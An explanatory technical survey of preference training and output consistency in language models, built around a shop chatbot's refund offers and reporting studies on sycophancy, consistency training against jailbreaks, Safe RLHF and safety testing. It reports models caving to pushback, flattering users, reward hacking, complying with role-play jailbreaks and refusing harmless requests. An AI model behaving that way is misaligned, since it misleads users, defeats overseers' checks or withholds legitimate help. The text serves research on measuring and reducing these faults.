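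A chatbot that always offers the exchange scores $a+b$ over the two wordings, and one that always offers credit scores 0. A chatbot that offers the exchange only in the first wording scores $a$, and one that offers it only in the second scores $b$. The two consistent chatbots have the same total score as the two inconsistent ones, $a+b$, so whatever $a$ and $b$ are, the consistent chatbots cannot both score higher than both inconsistent ones.

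Pres and colleagues propose a consistency function $\phi$ that scores several prompts and answers together. The model answers each prompt $x_i$ separately with $y_i$, and the aim is a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\;y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]$$

For many purposes, a simple form of $\phi$ is enough. It uses a relation $R$ between prompts and a relation $S$ between answers:

$$\phi = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } R \text{ holds between the prompts but } S \text{ fails between the answers} \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

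In the missing box example, $R$ holds if two messages contain the same question, and $S$ holds if the two answers contain the same offer. This is a case of invariance, in which a change to the prompt should not affect the answer: $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $f$ is the model's behaviour and $g$ is the change.

The other main case is equivariance, in which a change to the prompt should change the answer in a matching way: $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$. If $g$ turns "Can I still return this?" into "Is it too late to return this?", then $g'$ swaps "yes" and "no". A chatbot that says "yes" to both questions is inconsistent.

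Consistency rules are easy to get slightly wrong. For factual consistency, Pres and colleagues require a model to give opposite verdicts on two statements that contradict each other. But "you bought the kettle in May" and "you bought the kettle in June" contradict each other and can both be false, so the rule would penalise a model that correctly rejects both.

A perfect $\phi$ also doesn't guarantee that the answers are right, since a chatbot can make the same false promise to everyone. Pres and colleagues warn that a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving overcautious answers, so they would still reward the quality of each answer.

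### Two wordings of one question

Suppose that before preference training the chatbot offers the exchange with probability 0.8 in the first wording and 0.3 in the second, and otherwise offers credit. If it answers one customer in each wording, the offers agree with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$$

and the average value of $\phi$ is −0.62. If both offers earn the same reward, the best policy for the RLHF objective is the reference policy itself. Training then leaves the agreement at 38%, although every customer gets an answer with the highest available score.

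Now suppose people prefer the exchange, and it scores 1 point more than credit in both wordings. At β = 1, this multiplies the odds of the exchange by $e$, or 2.72. The probabilities rise to 0.916 and 0.538, and the agreement rises to 53%. Larger rewards, or a weaker penalty, raise it further:

| Reward difference divided by β | Exchange, first wording | Exchange, second wording | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
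| 0 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.916 | 0.538 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.967 | 0.760 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.896 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 98% |

In every row of this table, the odds of the exchange are 9.3 times as high with the first wording as with the second. Agreement improves only because both probabilities get close to 1, where a large difference in odds makes little difference to the probability.

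Training towards the same preference for both wordings can also make the offers agree less often for a while. If the chatbot had started with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 of offering the exchange under the two wordings, its offers would have agreed 88% of the time, nearly always on credit. A reward difference of 3 at β = 1 raises those probabilities to 0.69 and 0.29. The chatbot then makes the preferred offer more often under both wordings, but its offers agree only 42% of the time.

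At temperature zero, the chatbot always makes the more probable offer. Before training, it would offer the exchange in the first wording and credit in the second. After training with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, it would offer the exchange in both. But if the exchange had started with a probability below 0.27 in a third wording, the chatbot would still offer credit there.

### Would more data or a stronger reward be enough?

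Pres and colleagues accept that training on single answers can produce consistent behaviour if the model is flexible enough and the data cover enough cases. One could therefore object that developers don't need $\phi$, only more data and a stronger reward.

The objection is strong for questions with one right answer. If the chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly in each of two wordings, the answers can differ in correctness on at most 10% of the questions. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit is 0.2%. A developer who can make the model accurate in every wording therefore also makes it consistent, without extra work.

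The objection is weaker when several answers are equally good. More ratings would only confirm that people like the exchange and store credit equally. The developer could fix this by choosing the exchange as the right offer and rewarding it for every wording of the question. But the developer would first have to notice the tie, and nobody can list every question that a shop's policy doesn't cover.

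A stronger reward helps only if the reward model ranks the offers the same way in both wordings. It also moves the policy further from the reference policy, which risks over-optimisation and collapse.

Pres and colleagues reply that developers have nearly exhausted the text available for training, while sycophancy and factual inconsistency persist. These failures show that current methods haven't solved the problem, but not that they can't. Pres and colleagues also concede that building such structure into a network's design has often gained little compared with training larger models. Their case is most convincing where the desired relation between answers is easier to state than the right answer. For example, checking that two customers got the same offer is easier than deciding what the offer should have been.

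### Answers that change with wording and length

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five rewordings of each, written by GPT-4o mini. On average, 15% to 30% of questions drew different answers across paraphrases. The answer was always the model's most probable option, so random sampling did not cause the differences. Depending on the benchmark, 2% to 5% of questions drew three different answers, and fewer than 1% drew all four.

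Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. This supports the view that better models become more consistent without a separate training objective for consistency. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. Six of these had almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They probably chose the same option number nearly every time, which would make them highly consistent despite their low accuracy.

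On the general-knowledge test MMLU, 28 of the 34 models were less accurate on the reworded questions than on the originals. The paper suggests that models may have seen the original questions in training. If so, some of the inconsistency comes from memorised wording and has little to do with preferences. Some rewordings may also have changed a question's meaning, and the paper calls for further checks of them.

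A model can also be inconsistent when the question stays the same but the answer gets longer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether models favour the same values, such as honesty or privacy, in short and long answers. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose a health condition. For the short answers, each model chose one of two actions, and the researchers inferred its preferences among 301 values from these choices. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument.

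The preferences expressed in short answers correlated only weakly with those in long answers. The long answers also varied with length, and lists of 5 arguments matched the longer lists less well than the longer lists matched each other. Nair and Wang tested base and aligned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The aligned versions were modestly more consistent between short and long answers. On a second set of 63 survey questions about topics such as crime and automation, alignment did not reliably improve consistency between long answers of different lengths.

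This comparison doesn't isolate preference training. Three of the aligned models used DPO, one used RLHF combined with model merging, and one used only instruction fine-tuning. The base models also follow instructions poorly, so some of the improvement may come from following the required format better. Choosing between two actions also measures something different from ranking a list of arguments, which would weaken the correlation even for a person with stable values.

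Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, applied several preference methods separately to the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model. Part of the preference data favoured safe replies to harmful requests. After DPO, the model answered 1.5% of requests from the same source as this data, down from 20%. The share it answered fell from 58% to 11% on a second set of requests and from 91% to 2% on a third.

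A shared preference for refusing made the model's behaviour much more uniform, but the model was still about seven times as likely to answer requests in the second set as those in the first. The fine-tuned model had seen no safety data, so the new data may explain much of the improvement. The three sets also contain different requests rather than paraphrases of the same ones.

A sound test of how preference training affects consistency across paraphrases would give the same model the same reworded questions just before and just after that training. None of these studies does so, and the effect remains uncertain. Researchers have made such before-and-after comparisons for sycophancy.

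### How preference data can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a failure of invariance in which the answer moves towards what the user appears to believe. Pres and colleagues express this with $\phi$ by letting $R$ hold between prompts that contain the same question but reveal different user preferences, and $S$ hold between answers that mean the same thing.

A well-known explanation comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who analysed human comparisons released by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). They also found that optimising a model against a learned reward sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. This can happen even if labellers don't want flattery, because a labeller who doesn't know the facts may find it more natural for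 a reply to agree with the user.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a bias makes the trained policy more sycophantic. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy endorses it. Let $m_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the replies that endorse the belief, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ the average over those that don't. Under the best policy for the RLHF objective, the probability of endorsing the belief changes by

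$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Sycophancy therefore increases if and only if agreeing replies have a higher average exponentiated reward than other replies. This is nearly the same as having a higher average reward when the KL penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weaker, a few highly rated replies can determine which average is higher.

Suppose the chatbot endorses a customer's false belief 20% of the time, and replies that correct the customer all score 1. 90% of the replies that agree score 0, and the other 10% are especially warm and fluent and score 4. The replies that agree therefore average only 0.4. At β = 10, training reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. At β = 1, it raises agreement to 37%, because the warm replies are weighted by $e^4$, or about 55. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect sycophancy to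 fall.

A modest bias in the reward has little effect when the reference policy is almost certain to correct the user, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then small. Shapira and colleagues report that agreement often received higher rewards in their experiments, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. This fits the mechanism, since a user may enjoy a flattering reply but be worse off for it later. But it is a company's account of a single update. Shapira and colleagues also say that most evidence linking preference training to sycophancy is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimisation method.

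### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In the rebuttal test, a user disputes the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the score is how often it switches to a wrong one. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with the user's stated view, with 50% as the neutral level. The social test averages several faults in personal advice, such as accepting a doubtful premise. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

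| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
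| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged, for an average rise of 0.3 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came during a final stage that used verifiable rewards instead of preferences.

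Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In all three families, the preferred responses activated it more than the rejected ones. So the preference data did lean towards sycophancy, as Sharma and colleagues would have predicted. But the fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly on average, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

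This evidence doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models could have learned sycophancy from that text.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect for one of the same models. In its test, OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. A rule labelled half of the 250,000 preference pairs it describes by ranking a large model's answer above a much smaller model's, and a GPT model judged the other half. Training on the rule-labelled pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The rule involves no human judgement of the answers, so a preference stage can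 increase sycophancy even when no labeller has favoured flattery. For the same reason, we can learn little from these results about the human comparisons used for models such as GPT-4o.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting how often answers change. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how much a user's claim influences it. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer and $b$ the option that the user suggests. The model's initial lead is

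$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p(\hat a) - \log p(b)$$

and the "push" is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to $b$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If the two options have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, the gap is 1.25 and a push of 1.5 is enough. If they have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, the gap is 3.86 and the same push leaves the answer unchanged. The second model looks more resistant but is just as easily influenced. The two wordings of the question about the missing box behave in the same way, since a larger reward hides the effect of the wording without reducing it.

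Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of five models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Post-training multiplied the models' typical lead by 2 to 20, but accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from a stranger described as usually wrong. When the researchers compared ten pairs of claims in each base model and its released version, the same claim in the pair had more influence in both versions in 196 of 200 cases, so this kind of deference comes from pretraining.

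The tendency to give way in conversation has a different origin, and was already present after supervised fine-tuning. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version abandoned them more often than its base did. Even on the fifth of questions where they had been most certain, released models abandoned 6% to 52% of their correct answers. DPO reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test similarly found a decrease in Tülu 3 and an increase in OLMo 3.

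The studies disagree about base models, which often gave way to rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' test. That test used longer written answers and rebuttals with arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured the probability of a single letter. Base models also produce more malformed text, which makes written answers harder to judge. Neither study covers the largest models. Both studies agree that preference training can raise or lower sycophancy depending on the data and the method, and that much of it may exist before that stage.

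### Less variety without more consistency

Preference training often makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, but it can also make answers to different wordings of a question less alike. Suppose the reward model scores the exchange 3 points above store credit for the first wording of the question about the missing box, but 3 points below it for the second. After training with β = 1, two answers to the first wording agree 98% of the time, up from 68%, and two answers to the second agree 96% of the time, up from 58%. Agreement between an answer to the first wording and an answer to the second falls from 38% to 3%. A developer who tested each wording separately would see very stable answers and could miss this inconsistency.

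The models that Yao and colleagues tested behaved much like this. Released versions typically gave their chosen option a probability between 0.89 and 1, so repeated samples would usually match. But when the user replied "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option, the models switched to X on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Most switched nearly as often when they had been certain as when they had not. Qwen2.5 was an exception. It switched on only about a quarter of its most certain answers, so a model trained this way can still be less likely to switch when it is more certain.

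According to Janiak and colleagues, a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF with PPO generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to prompts unlike the training data, but produced less diverse outputs. In their own experiments, Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and combined three measures of diversity, based on similarity of meaning, logical entailment and repeated phrases. The combined score differed little between the methods. On similarity of meaning alone, responses were less diverse after PPO, DPO and KTO (a method that needs only a good or bad label for each response) than after supervised fine-tuning. ORPO, which combines preference training with continued imitation of good answers, was the exception.

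The loss of variety therefore depends on the method and on what one measures. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the overall differences were small because their training data contained only instruction-following tasks. Their main experiments also used a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

Variety is also easier to restore than consistency. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased diversity for every method Janiak and colleagues tested. Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers more alike, but it cannot make a chatbot answer two wordings of a question the same way if its most probable answer differs between them.

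## Methods that add explicit requirements on outputs

A shop may want its chatbot to make the same offer however a customer words the question, or never to promise a refund after 30 days. It can require this directly instead of relying on preference training to produce it. The requirement can be part of the training objective, a test that the finished model must pass, or the software that generates the text. The constrained variant of DPO does something similar, but it constrains only the order of two recorded responses, while other methods constrain what the model produces.

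### Training a model to match its own better answer

Pres and colleagues distinguish two ways of training on their consistency function φ. A hard constraint allows only models that satisfy the requirement exactly, while a soft constraint adds the average of φ, multiplied by a weight, to the usual objective. A softmax model cannot rule out inconsistent answers completely, so in practice consistency training only makes them rarer.

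*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only the request, such as "Can I return a kettle after 45 days?" The wrapped prompt adds text that should make no difference, such as "Your colleague promised me I could." In a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the added text might ask the model to play a character who never says no.

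The output-level version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The model first answers the clean prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt, by minimising

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{clean}} \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y_{\text{clean}} \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. Nobody has to write the right answers. If the developer later changes the rules for how the model should respond, a model that follows the new rules will also generate new targets.

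The activation-level version, activation consistency training (ACT), compares the model's internal state instead of its answers. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, computes a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. ACT minimises the squared distance between these vectors for the two prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[ \left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

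Here $t$ is a token position and $l$ a layer. The average covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on every position made the model behave erratically. The idea came from an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Irpan and colleagues ran the model on the wrapped prompt and replaced its vectors with those from the clean prompt, which raised the share of answers that resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%.

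They compared both versions with DPO, using the answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and the answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of older answers from weaker models. The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent, come from separate training runs for sycophancy and for jailbreaks:

| Training | Resisted wrong suggestions | General-knowledge accuracy | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests answered |
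|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Older fixed data | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |

DPO made this model more sycophantic. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause, since a model that already resists most suggestions will often give nearly the same answer to both prompts, and DPO works poorly on pairs of nearly identical answers. DPO did best on Gemma 2 2B, but the three other Gemma models resisted wrong suggestions 7 to 11 percentage points more often after training with either consistency method than after DPO.

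The older sycophancy answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which probably explains the large loss of accuracy. For jailbreaks, the older answers came from the previous Gemini model, and the model trained on them answered more harmless requests than the BCT model did, so fresh data is not always better.

BCT nearly eliminated the jailbreaks but made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Those 105 requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues found other BCT settings that improved safety less but led to fewer refusals of harmless requests, and they expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals.

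BCT trains on answers that the model wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the wrapped prompt throughout training. A frozen copy sees the clean prompt and scores each token of the answer, and training reduces

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

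Across three model families, models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fine-tuning on fixed answers and 8.1% with the new method. Fine-tuning on fixed answers also caused some large losses of ability, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. The new method largely avoided these losses.

Under this formula, training can at best make the model answer the wrapped prompt exactly as the frozen copy answers the clean one. Suppose the shop's chatbot makes the false promise 1% of the time when asked plainly and 30% of the time when the customer mentions a colleague. Perfect training would bring the 30% down to 1%, but no further.

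A developer can improve on this by giving the frozen copy information that the trained model lacks. Han and colleagues put safety facts in the frozen copy's instructions and trained the model to mention them unprompted. Their method did at least as well as fine-tuning on all three models they tested. A shop could likewise put its refund policy in the frozen copy's instructions, so that the targets would be correct as well as consistent.

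### When the user's hint is right

Consistency training treats the added text as irrelevant, but a user's suggestion is sometimes correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained a small Gemma model and a small Llama model with BCT, ACT and two related methods. The training data had multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". About 80% of the hints were wrong.

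All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often. To test whether the models still followed correct hints, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without a hint and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

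A model may not be able to do better. "I believe the answer is B" contains no argument, so a model that doesn't know the answer can only tell a good hint from a bad one if it recognises the right answer once someone points to it. The loss still matters in practice, because a customer who writes "I think you extended the limit to 60 days for Christmas" may well be right, and a shop would want the chatbot to check this rather than ignore it.

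The protection also depends on where the hint appears. Gupta and colleagues always put the training hints before the question. In a test with varied positions, every method removed at least 80% of the harmful influence when the hint came first, but ACT and a method that matches attention patterns removed only 14% to 28% when the hint came after the answer options. A developer who tested only the trained position would overestimate how much the model had improved. Varying the position during training, as Chua and colleagues originally did, changes where the protection works.

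Training also left the mechanism behind the hint's influence largely in place. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry the hint to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values for the prompt without a hint, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

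### Choosing what has to stay the same

The value of a consistency requirement is limited by how well it measures whether answers are the same. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) wanted a model to give equally informative advice to men and women. GRPO normally compares several answers to one prompt, but they grouped the answers to the male and female versions of a question together. In one pair, both prompts asked which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, but one ended with "I am a boy" and the other with "I am a girl".

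The reward combines the Shannon entropy of the reply, which is high when a text uses many different symbols about equally often, with a measure of how close the entropies of the male and female replies are. Neither quantity depends on what the replies recommend. For example, the reward would score "Refunds within 30 days" and "Refunds within 60 days" as perfectly consistent, because replacing one digit with another leaves the pattern of frequencies, and therefore the entropy, unchanged.

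Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters brought the average entropies closer together. On questions about jobs, they were 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. Neither the original gap (p = 0.07) nor the one on investment questions (p = 0.16) was statistically significant at the 5% level, so there was little inconsistency of this kind to remove. The results also can't show whether men and women received the same recommendations. A reward based on the overlap between the recommended colleges would come closer to what a developer wants.

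### How a model becomes consistently wrong

Suppose the chatbot wrongly answers "Can I return a kettle after 45 days?" with "Yes, just bring the receipt", but says no when a customer phrases the question differently. If the shop uses the plain question as the clean prompt, BCT trains the chatbot to say yes to the other wording too, which makes it consistent but gives more customers the false promise. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods can make a model consistently unsafe in this way. For jailbreaks, they trained only on requests that the model refused when asked directly.

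Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens without such a safeguard. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. After this training, the models also confirmed wrong answers.

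ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, so the direction of its effect is less certain. Both methods reduced the rate of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, ACT by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, who started with models that mostly answered clean prompts well. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even in the answers used as training targets. Across five methods that generate training answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base models but hardly changed in Meta's instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani credit RLHF with this protection, but the comparison doesn't separate RLHF from anything else Meta did between the two versions.

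Some of the other methods sample several answers and train on the one with the highest score, which can be the model's confidence in the answer. Africa and Mani prove that this makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it. Suppose 30% of the chatbot's answers contain the false promise. If those answers always score higher than the rest, the best of three contains the promise with probability 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. If they always score lower, the probability is 0.3³ = 0.027.

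In their experiments, however, the score was mostly unrelated to misbehaviour, and training on a single unselected answer often reduced reward hacking just as well. They conclude that much of the reduction comes from training on the model's own text. Training on a single unselected answer barely changed the sycophancy rate (−0.7 points), whereas asking the model to revise its draft raised it by 7.8 points.

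Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces stable behaviour and suppresses unstable behaviour. As evidence, they report that the answers of a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect, because a difference between two models does not show how much either one's answers change with the prompt. The models had also learned both faults artificially. Even without this evidence, consistency training carries a risk, because any method that takes its targets from the model can pass on the model's errors.

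### Limits on expected harm

Consistency training says nothing about how harmful an answer is. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a limit on harm to the training objective. People make two separate judgements about each pair of responses: which is more helpful, and which is more harmful. One network learns a reward $r$ from the judgements of helpfulness, and another learns a cost $C$ from the judgements of harm. Training then looks for the policy that solves

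$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

together with a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy. The software maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. It raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is too high and lowers it when there is room to spare, so the developer sets the limit on harm and doesn't have to guess the right weight.

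The separation addresses a problem in Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, where labellers had to prioritise either helpfulness or harmlessness in a single ranking. But Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a final test on prompts not used in training.

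They train the model with a stricter limit than the real one, to leave a margin for error. The trained model then answers $m$ test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If their average cost is $\bar{C}$ and their standard deviation is $s$, the upper bound on the true average cost is

$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of error. The procedure returns the model only if $U$ is at most zero. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

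Suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 1,000 test answers, the bound is −0.2 + 1.646 × 0.063 = −0.10, and the model passes. With 100 answers, the bound is −0.2 + 1.660 × 0.2 = 0.13, and the model fails because there are too few answers to rule out a true average above zero.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples, and that users' prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts may become more common after release and that users may reword requests to avoid detection.

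The guarantee covers one run of the procedure, so it does not hold if a developer keeps submitting new models until one passes. At $\delta$ = 0.1, if 20 unacceptable models each independently have a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

The theorem also concerns only the average of a modelled cost, which can be low even when a few answers are harmful. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are false promises with a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.58 and the model can pass comfortably.

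Another difficulty is the cost model's zero point. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's loss that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, which helps make zero the boundary between them. Chittepu and colleagues used only the Bradley–Terry loss, so their cost model's zero point is as arbitrary as a reward model's, even though it determines which models pass.

The procedure returned a model in all 30 trials at $\delta$ = 0.1, and according to the cost model, every one met the limit on a large held-out set. This agrees with the theorem, but since every candidate passed, the trials don't show whether the test would reject a model that exceeded the limit. The method also seems to have improved the models. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, GPT-4 compared the new method's responses to 100 prompts with Safe RLHF's. It rated the new method's responses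 less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, and more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

### What a clean test record establishes

A developer who cares about the share of bad answers can count violations instead of averaging costs. If a model breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance that $n$ independent conversations contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

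$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.0010$$

A violation rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 violations in a million conversations. If $n$ conversations contain no violations, the upper bound on the rate is close to $3/n$, so a developer needs about 3 million conversations without a violation to show that the rate is below one in a million. A single violation among 3,000 conversations raises the bound to about 0.16%.

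The conversations have to be independent samples of what users will write. Thirty answers to each of 100 prompts also make 3,000 answers, but they test only 100 prompts. If 2% of customers use a wording that always produces the false promise, the probability that none of 100 randomly chosen prompts contains that wording is 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13%. The bound does not apply to someone deliberately looking for a prompt that produces the promise, because that person's prompts aren't sampled from the test distribution.

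The bound also assumes that the checker catches every violation. If it misses half of them at random, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%. If it misses every violation of some kind, such as promises in another language, no number of tests can establish an upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

### Searching for low-reward outputs

Reinforcement learning, like testing, produces few examples of rare failures, and even fewer as training makes them rarer. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) introduced RePULSe, a method that searches for these failures. They developed it because even a failure that happens once in a million answers is a large risk when a model handles billions of queries.

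RePULSe defines a search distribution that favours outputs with low rewards but still takes account of how likely the current policy is to produce them:

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\kappa\, r(x,y)}$$

This is the formula for the best RLHF policy with the sign of the reward reversed and the current policy as the reference. The constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. In the kettle example, the false promise has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of −3. It makes up 40% of the search distribution at $\kappa$ = 1 and 98% at $\kappa$ = 2.

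Nobody can sample from this distribution exactly, so RePULSe trains a second language model to approximate it. Each training step raises the average reward in the usual way and lowers the log-probability of the outputs that the second model generates. A weight $\alpha$ balances the two.

Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a very small model that completed the sentence "This man is a" with at most two tokens. This let them calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion, which they defined using a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

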